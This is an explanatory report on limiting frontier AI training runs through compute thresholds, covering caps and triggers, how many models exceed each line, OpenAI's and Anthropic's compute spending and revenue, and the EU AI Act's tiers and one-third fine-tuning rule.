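# Limiting a Few Frontier AI Training Runs While Leaving Deployment Free

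## What a narrow limit on frontier training is meant to do

A limit on frontier training restricts the largest AI training runs but not the use of the models they produce. A frontier training run is one large enough to produce a model at or near the highest capability then available. Since 2023, governments have put compute thresholds into laws and executive orders, and researchers have drafted treaties around them. They worry that more capable systems could help someone build biological or cyber weapons, or could slip out of human control. The approach is appealing because, if the danger comes from a handful of enormous training runs, a government can restrict those and let hospitals, banks and software firms keep using AI as before.

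### How developers make and run a model

Developers build a large model in stages. The first, pretraining, usually takes the most computing. It adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model gets better at predicting a very large body of data. Post-training is any further training of the pretrained model. It includes fine-tuning on smaller, more specialised data, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants more of. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, these later steps need far less computing than pretraining.

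Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. Much of it serves customers, but developers also run their own models inside the company, often before release and often for AI research. This is called internal deployment. A single request takes very little computing compared with a training run, but with hundreds of millions of users, inference over a popular model's life can use far more than training did. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing for inference and half for research and training.

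Capability can also grow or spread without a new frontier run. Inference-time scaling means getting better results from a trained model by using more compute on each task. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it gains some of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it.

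Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a worked example. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years if they ran at half their peak speed. At the same pace, 10²⁶ FLOP would take those 16 chips two centuries, or 12,000 chips a little over three months.

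### Why training compute became the handle

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would rather limit dangerous capabilities directly, but they limit training compute, measured in FLOP, because no one can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the same reason and adds that governments often learn what a system can do only after training or even deployment, when someone may already have stolen it or done harm with it. Developers can, however, estimate training compute before a run starts.

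Frontier training also takes a conspicuous amount of equipment. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading AI supercomputers have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. Academic groups and start-ups cannot afford that, so Belfield expects that international rules would need to cover only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He also finds that the AI chip supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

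A limit on training compute matters only if compute affects what a model can do, and so far it has had a large effect. A model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, where early versions scored close to zero and performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but that explanation may not help a regulator much, since a weapon recipe that is almost right also fails.

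The link between training compute and capability is also weakening in some cases. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its pretraining used more data than that of any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI's algorithms lagged behind those of its rivals. A FLOP total is therefore a decent way to choose which models to examine, but it doesn't reliably show how dangerous any one of them is. The law article similarly recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating the threshold.

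A developer can easily count the compute it uses because it has the logs, but outsiders mostly cannot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the arrangements in the EU, the US and the UK and finds that none includes an independent technical means of checking the figure a developer reports. People also disagree about what belongs in the total. Most published estimates include only the final pretraining run, while the EU AI Act also includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

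### Trigger thresholds and training caps

"Compute threshold" can mean either a trigger threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which duties such as testing or reporting apply, or a training cap, which is an amount above which training is forbidden. The two are easy to confuse because the same numbers are used for both. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as a trigger threshold, above which a developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A treaty proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues uses the same figure as a training cap. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice that much compute, so training a model of that size would bring extra duties under the Act and be forbidden under the proposed treaty.

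*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI treaties, lists eight proposals, four of which include numerical caps. These caps vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft to 10²⁷ in the proposals of Miotti and Aguirre. Those three proposals also set a trigger for licensing or monitoring at one hundredth of the cap, so that developers would face oversight well before they reached the prohibited level.

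Under a trigger, the developer pays for tests and reports and may face some delay. Belfield expects all this to amount to a small fraction of what development already costs. Under a cap, the developer and everyone who would have used the model go without it. Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits and losses to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their draft. A trigger stops nothing on its own, so its protection depends on what the regulator does with the test results, whereas a cap works even if nobody has recognised the danger first.

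### The argument for keeping it narrow

In arguing for a narrow rule, Belfield writes that "only a few companies" can carry out frontier runs, and that they do so "only once or twice a year". Each run takes months, uses a large part of the company's chips, and follows a lot of internal planning, so sharing a risk assessment with the government would add little to what the company already does. Smaller runs would not face this requirement. He also expects the threshold to rise over time so that it continues to affect only a small number of systems.

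That argument is for a trigger, but Scher and colleagues apply part of it to a cap. Their agreement stops new large-scale training while people keep their access to current AI. The United States and China each use their own means to verify compliance, which is meant to limit the parties' autonomy as little as possible. The limits are still substantial, because the draft also requires governments to register and monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s and to restrict some AI research. A proposal can therefore forbid only a narrow set of activities and still need broad enforcement.

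There is a technical argument for leaving inference free, as well as a political one. In a large training run, chips must constantly exchange the corrections they compute for the model's parameters, whereas a chatbot's answer is only a small amount of text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference. An inspector could let, say, 128 chips communicate with one another at full speed but limit their outside connection, so that they could send out answers but not efficiently join a larger training run. If this works, a government could permit inference and check for training without reading anyone's code.

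Scher and colleagues favour exempting inference because they want to stop before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running. Once such a model exists, they write, controls have to cover inference too, and those controls would be more invasive. Scher and Thiergart similarly warn that international coordination may in future have to focus on inference or post-training. Belfield writes that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if scaling laws began to fail, or if better algorithms or distributed training let developers do without giant data centres.

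Legislators and treaty drafters have used five design choices to keep a limit narrow:

- Sparing existing models, or grandfathering, exempts models that existed before a rule took effect or gives them longer to comply. It avoids taking away something that people already use.
- Exempting fine-tuning and inference confines the rule to the making of new large models. Businesses that adapt or run a model then have no new duties.
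- Tiering attaches heavier duties to larger models or larger developers and lighter ones to the rest. Most of the industry sits in the light tiers.
- A small-firm carve-out exempts developers below a set size, usually by revenue or spending, or lightens their duties.
- A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, so that a mistaken limit does not last for ever.

Each of these makes a rule less burdensome by narrowing what it covers, but the danger may turn out to lie in what the rule no longer covers.

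### How many models sit above each line

How narrow a threshold is depends on how many models are above it. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, plus 22 more that it believed were below that level but could not confidently rule out. Epoch calculated training compute directly when developers had published enough about the model or the hardware. For many of the others, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. It gave no figure for eight of the 33.

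| Line (training FLOP) | Models above it | Date | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | at least 324 | May 2025 | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁴ | 50 to 100 | mid-2025 | Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁵ | 33, and 22 uncertain | mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁶ | 2, among those with a figure | mid-2025 | Epoch AI |

The 33 models on Epoch's list come from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. OpenAI alone has eight in a little over two years, so "once or twice a year" is wrong for the bigger firms at a threshold of 10²⁵. But Belfield was writing about 10²⁶, and the claim about few companies and few runs held up there. In mid-2025, Epoch's figures put only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above that line, and the Opus estimate was speculative. On these figures, raising the threshold tenfold reduces the number of firms covered from twelve to two.

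Those counts are more than a year old, and the number is growing fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the largest training run of each year from investment, chip price-performance and the length of the run. It then distributes compute across the year's other models in the pattern seen since 2010 and counts how many exceed the threshold. Its median projection is about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

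The range around that median is wide, from 61 models in 2030 in the conservative scenario to 528 in the aggressive one. The conservative scenario assumes that disappointing progress halts investment growth, that the largest cluster stays at around $30 billion, and that only one or two developers keep spending at that level. Even then, more models end up above the 10²⁶ line than were above the 10²⁵ line in 2025. The projection covers only notable models and does not count post-trained versions separately.

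### Fixed lines and relative lines

The same thing has already happened at a lower threshold. According to Epoch AI, only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020, developers released over 40 of that size in 2023 alone, and there were at least 324 by May 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. On Epoch's somewhat faster trend of 4.6 times a year, a threshold set at today's largest run would be about a tenth of the largest run after eighteen months and about a hundredth after three years.

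As more firms become able to afford training runs above a fixed line, the effect depends on whether the line is a trigger for regulation or a cap. With a trigger, more models become subject to regulation, including many from firms well behind the leaders, and the regulator either hires more people or stops reading the reports. With a cap that holds, no models are trained above the line, but the cap constrains more firms and prevents more business. A cap that initially binds three companies can come to bind thirty without any change in its wording.

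The obvious fix is to set the threshold relative to the largest run. Epoch AI does this in its database, which defines a "frontier model" as one that was among the top five by training compute when it was released. A regulator could instead set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run to date. The largest on Epoch's mid-2025 list was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵. Six of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure were above that. In Epoch's median scenario, about 11 notable models a year would be within a tenth of the largest run in 2030, while a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would have accumulated 235 models by then. The estimate of 11 is uncertain because Epoch extrapolates it from what it calls a weak historical trend, and the estimates in its two other scenarios are 3 and 56.

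A threshold set relative to the frontier will probably stay narrow for longer than a fixed one, because it stops covering older models as the frontier advances. But GPT-4 did not become less capable when Grok-3 came out, and whether that matters depends on the risk in question. A relative threshold suits concerns about abilities nobody has seen yet, since these will most likely appear first in frontier models. If the concern is a particular ability, such as competent help with a pathogen, the threshold should be set at the compute where that ability begins, and should fall as better algorithms reduce the compute required.

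Relative lines also create an awkward incentive, because one company's giant run raises the line for everybody and frees rivals just behind it from their duties. A relative line is stranger still as a cap. If the cap equals the largest run so far, it is a freeze, and if it is some multiple of that run, it lets runs grow in steps, since each legal run makes room for a larger one. Someone also has to know how large the largest run was, which at present means trusting the developer's figure or accepting an estimate that may be off by a factor of two. A fixed line that a regulator raises from time to time, as Belfield has in mind, avoids the incentive but needs a regulator who keeps up and can tell when raising the line is safe.

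Any actual limit on frontier training therefore has to be judged on two points. The first is whether it still covers what is dangerous when developers can raise capability at inference time, copy it by distillation, or reach it with less compute than before. The second is whether its burden stays confined to a few runs or spreads, through growth in compute or through enforcement, to firms and uses that the rule was supposed to leave alone.

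## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending shows about economic reach

A limit on frontier training leaves the rest of the AI business largely unaffected only if the forbidden runs are a small part of what AI companies spend and the companies can keep earning without them. OpenAI and Anthropic are the two developers whose finances outsiders know best. Anthropic published a prospectus on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, and the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. Final training runs seem to be a surprisingly small part of the spending. It is much harder to tell how much the companies would earn without them.

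### How the two companies divide their compute

For OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI separated the final training runs, which directly produced the released models, from the research around them. It started from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024. These listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted the $1 billion as $2 billion of actual spending. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

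Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give about $130 million and the high ones about $1.2 billion, so the total is very uncertain. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a central estimate of about $500 million for all the released models, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. The other $4.5 billion went on things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If inference is included, final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute bill.

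Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final training runs took 22.6% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models.

Anthropic's prospectus did not separate training from research, so outsiders can't estimate the spending on its final training runs in the same way. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of that, down from at most 44% a year earlier. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude accounted for at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, for training,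 research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

OpenAI's later figures are less detailed. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D that year and $6.05 billion for "cost of revenue", the cost of delivering its products. Those payments split 64 to 36, whereas Epoch AI puts the split of OpenAI's compute that year at about half and half. OpenAI also rents from other cloud companies, which may explain some of the difference. Epoch reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The technology news site The Decoder reports a company forecast of $32 billion for model training alone.

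### Why the published shares disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because Denain and Wu measured spending, but legal thresholds are set in FLOP. Developers keep the chips in a final run busy almost continuously, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Suppose research chips do half as much useful arithmetic per dollar as chips in a final run. A final run with 10% of the R&D money would then account for 18% of the R&D FLOP.

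Training's share of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending depends on what counts as training. The share is 74% if compute is divided into only training and inference and every experiment counts as training, but 7% if only final runs count. Which figure is relevant depends on what a limit would forbid.

Inference spending is just as hard to estimate. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion to serve paying users. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute that year. On these figures, inference makes up nearly half of combined inference and R&D compute spending if free users are included, and a third if they are not. These figures exclude the computing that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

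Internal use makes R&D and inference even harder to separate. Anthropic's staff run Claude for research, and that computing counts as R&D. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference, because the model has to produce outputs before the developer can reward them, yet Denain and Wu count it as training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites an older figure based on energy, in which inference made up 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021. That figure covers everything Google did with machine learning, so it is weak evidence about a company that mainly builds frontier models.

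### A worked budget

A hypothetical firm spends $10 billion a year on compute, with $4 billion going to serving customers and $6 billion to R&D. Final training runs, including their post-training, take a tenth of the R&D money, as at OpenAI in 2024. The rest of the R&D split is an assumption: $1.8 billion for large experiments, $1.6 billion for reinforcement learning outside the final runs, and $2 billion for small experiments, data generation and internal use.

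| What the ban covers | Compute affected | Share of R&D compute | Share of whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | $0.6 billion | 10% | 6% |
| Final runs and large experiments | $2.4 billion | 40% | 24% |
| Final runs, large experiments and all reinforcement learning | $4.0 billion | 67% | 40% |

If large experiments took half as much of the budget and small ones took the difference, the last two rows would fall to 15% and 31%. The exact numbers matter less than the gap between a ban on final runs alone, which affects very little spending, and almost any extension of it, which affects several times as much.

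A training cap would apply to any run above its threshold, though, including runs the developer calls experiments. If chips run at a quarter of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, Denain and Wu's method for converting FLOP into dollars puts the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP at about $225 million and 10²⁴ FLOP at about $2.2 million. A cap at 10²⁶ would therefore cover final runs and perhaps a few very large experiments. The MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ would forbid any run costing more than about $2 million, and a company that spends billions on research probably has many of those.

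Explicitly exempting experiments would keep the burden down but create a large loophole. A big enough experiment produces a frontier model, which the developer could use internally without releasing it.

The table also understates what a firm would stop doing. Some experiments prepare for a final run, and a firm that cannot carry out the run has less reason to pay for them, so a ban on 6% of the budget could affect a quarter of it.

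### Whether the companies could live on existing models

A firm that stops training still has its chips. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so chips can, at least in principle, move from research to serving customers. In the worked example, moving the $0.6 billion of compute from final runs would let the firm serve 15% more customers, and moving the full $4 billion would let it serve twice as many.

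Anthropic could probably have sold that capacity in 2026. It said in the prospectus that customer demand regularly exceeded its available compute. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, which was one of the main reasons for its $567 million operating loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Chips freed from training could have replaced some of this rented compute.

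The revenue figures behind these comparisons differ in reliability. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports that Zitron obtained OpenAI's accounts and that the *Financial Times* confirmed them with people familiar with the matter. Anthropic's 2026 figures come from unaudited interim statements. OpenAI's 2026 figure is a forecast from a company presentation, reported in CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*.

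| Revenue | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | audited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | audited |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $36 billion | company forecast |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | unaudited |

On these numbers, Anthropic looks able to support itself on revenue from its existing models, at least for a while. In the first half of 2026, it kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. It made an operating loss of $693 million in that period, but without the $5.93 billion it spent on compute for training, research and internal use, it would have made an operating profit of more than $5 billion. OpenAI was in a weaker position in 2025, when it would have lost about $1.7 billion even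 without its $19.18 billion of R&D spending.

A ban on final training runs would not directly affect most of the AI industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. The rest probably ran recommendation systems, open-weight models, image generators and the like. If final runs still took 7% of OpenAI's compute, they used about 1% of the world's.

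A cap would not necessarily stop new products either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it still became OpenAI's flagship. A cap set at GPT-4.5's level would have let OpenAI release GPT-5 and keep the revenue. This strengthens the economic argument for a cap but weakens the safety argument, because the same cap would also leave room for more dangerous models.

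### What revenue and capital spending assume

A new model does not hold its lead for long. Sevilla and colleagues examined a claim by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that each model earns back its own development cost. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for about four months, from August to December 2025. In that time OpenAI earned about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference. The remaining $2 billion was less than the roughly $5 billion it had spent on R&D in the four months before the launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly.

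GPT-5 lost ground to a newer rival, which suggests that a company has to keep training to keep its customers if its competitors keep training. A limit that bound every developer would have held the rival back too. If GPT-5 had kept earning $2 billion every four months, it would have earned back $5 billion in ten months. How much a training limit would cost a company therefore depends heavily on whether its competitors face the same limit. A country that restricts only its own developers would expose them to the losses that Sevilla and colleagues describe.

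Even a universal limit would not protect the leading companies from competition forever. Epoch AI finds that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. If developers of open models kept improving them below the cap, the leading companies would soon be selling something people could get almost for free. Customers would benefit, so part of the loss to OpenAI and Anthropic would not be a loss to the wider economy.

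The 2026 revenue figures are also hard to interpret. New models helped raise OpenAI's annualised revenue by about 20% in July, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, relaying the *Financial Times*. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Claude was weaker relative to its rivals, though he also mentions seasonal effects. Some of these changes probably came from customers switching between the two companies, which would matter much less under a universal limit.

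But some of it was new business. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, and much of the growth came from companies that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Customers switching from OpenAI can hardly explain all of that growth. Better models made it worth paying for work that earlier ones did badly. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports.

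The companies have also signed contracts that make sense only if this growth continues. By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. Its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is easier to leave because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Customers have no comparable obligation to Anthropic, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that slower demand would reduce its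 margins.

Moving chips to inference helps less at this scale. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If it used all the new capacity to serve customers and earned at the same rate, its revenue would be about $700 billion a year. OpenAI hopes to reach half that much in 2030. For Anthropic to sell all that capacity, it would have to cut prices sharply, or its customers would have to find uses for far more computing per task.

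A limit would also affect other companies. Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-centre business expect much of their revenue to come from contracts with OpenAI. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. It also doubts that the leading developers can keep quadrupling their compute each year for much longer, because the chip industry would have to grow extraordinarily fast to supply them. Some of the growth that a limit appeared to prevent might therefore not have happened anyway.

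OpenAI's forecasts give a rough idea of what slower training would cost it. It expects total revenue of $840 billion through 2030. An earlier forecast, reported by The Decoder, put training spending over the same period at nearly $440 billion. If a limit ended all that spending, OpenAI would have less cash than planned only if it also lost more than $440 billion of revenue, a little over half the total. If the limit stopped only final runs, and these took a tenth of the training money, OpenAI would save $44 billion, and losing about 5% of its revenue would cancel out the saving. Both calculations ignore the inference costs that OpenAI would avoid by selling less, so the true break-even points are somewhat higher.

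A narrow ban therefore saves a company little compared with the growth it gives up. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $36 billion a year, it would earn only $180 billion over the five years, and saving the whole training budget would not cover the shortfall. Revenue would not stay that flat, because ChatGPT has close to a billion users among about six billion people online, and existing models can still spread. But OpenAI expects its revenue to grow almost tenfold by 2030, and it would be surprising if better models accounted for less than a twentieth of total revenue. Even a ban on final runs alone would probably cost OpenAI more than it saved.

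## The EU AI Act: tiers, existing models and fine-tuning

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, into two tiers and places heavier duties on providers of models in the upper tier. It does not forbid anyone to train a model. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. The European Commission enforces providers' duties through its AI Office.

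### The two tiers

The Act defines a general-purpose model only loosely, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a compute threshold. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose because it does only one task, and a model below the threshold can qualify if its abilities are unusually broad.

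In the lower tier, the provider must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. These duties do not include testing the model for dangerous abilities.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Assessing and reducing risk starts with the large pretraining run and continues as long as the model is in use.

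The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Since the Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before pretraining starts, it should hear of a frontier run at about the time the run begins. It has no explicit power to stop the run, but it can demand information, evaluate the model, require safeguards or a recall from the market, and impose fines.

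### Ways out of the upper tier, and into it

A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. It would usually argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, citing benchmark results or forecasts. The provider bears the burden of proof and must keep meeting its obligations while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because it reasons that the risk still exists and needs managing.

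The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the standard rises with the frontier. The provider of a new 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP model would have had a weak case for leaving the upper tier in 2023, when GPT-4 had used only slightly more compute, but should have a much better one now. The threshold for entering the tier stays fixed, and each provider has to make its own case for leaving.

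The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months. Designation is the Act's main way of covering a small model that turns out to be dangerous, but it works only if somebody notices the danger. The Commission may also change the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through secondary legislation.

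### What counts towards the total

The Act counts compute from activities meant to improve a model before deployment. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access does not count, so a developer just above the threshold could get below it by publishing its data. Failed experiments don't count, and neither does the training of a stronger model that the developer uses for distillation. Estimates may be off by 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

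*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a more general rule. A computation would count if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The study applies this rule to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹, so self-play used roughly 500 times as much compute as training. The study counts the self-play because the games were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them.

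Synthetic data that could be used to train any model would not count under that rule. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the Act's preamble, which lists synthetic data among the things to include. They also want developers to estimate compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the model's design, and report both figures. In 23 cases where both estimates existed, they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A much larger gap would suggest that a developer had left something out.

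Under these rules, compute used for inference counts toward a model's training total when it produces training material, but not when it answers a user. Inference-time scaling can therefore make a model more capable without raising that total. Erben and colleagues give this as one reason training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that heavy inference might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. The figures are illustrative, but such a model would be in the lower tier, where the Act does not require anyone to test it for danger.

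This gap matters less for models already above the threshold. Their providers must keep assessing risk after release, and those assessments should cover what these models can do with more inference compute.

### Existing models and their updates

The Act only delays its rules for existing models. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while providers of newer models have had duties since 2 August 2025. Some treaty drafts would permanently allow existing models, but the Act requires every model still on offer after the 2027 deadline to meet its rules. The Commission makes some allowance for what providers cannot undo. For example, they do not have to retrain an old model or make it unlearn data where that is impossible, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

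Most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list were probably on sale in the EU before the cut-off, so the delay covered much of the frontier at the time. Developers keep changing such models, but the Commission is generous about updates. It considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run and treats everything the provider later does to it as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that the provider's own updates never create a new model.

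The later deadline applies to an old model throughout its life. A developer could therefore take a base model it was already selling in 2024, put it through extensive reinforcement learning in 2026 and release a far stronger version, apparently without having to comply until August 2027. A rival that reached the same ability with a new pretraining run would have to comply immediately. For two years, the Act thus gives developers more time to comply if they improve an old model without a new frontier run, though they lose this advantage once they move to a newer base model.

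Third parties get less time to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that those that significantly change an old model after 2 August 2025 have duties immediately, but only for their own modifications.

### The one-third rule for fine-tuning

A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* said that many European businesses modify existing models, and that small changes should not bring the full set of duties. The Commission therefore treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

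For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the fine-tuning threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that fine-tunes it with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has no provider duties, but one that uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and has to notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model and report serious incidents. At the compute prices used earlier for training budgets, reaching the threshold costs about $22 million. If the company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took, the threshold falls to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs about $7.5 million to reach.

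Almost every customer that fine-tunes a model, such as a hospital, bank or software firm, will stay well below that threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that when Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 405B on examples of good answers, it used about 1% of the pretraining compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its test and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

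The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the ratio of compute is about the same as the ratio of data. In effect, a modifier crosses the threshold by training the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did.

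The amount of data is a poor guide to how much a model's abilities change, though. Erben and colleagues cite the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 80% of its compute for pretraining and 20% for post-training. The post-training greatly improved the model's reasoning with about a quarter of the compute used for pretraining. If another company had done that post-training on DeepSeek's base model, it would have used too little compute to reach the one-third threshold.

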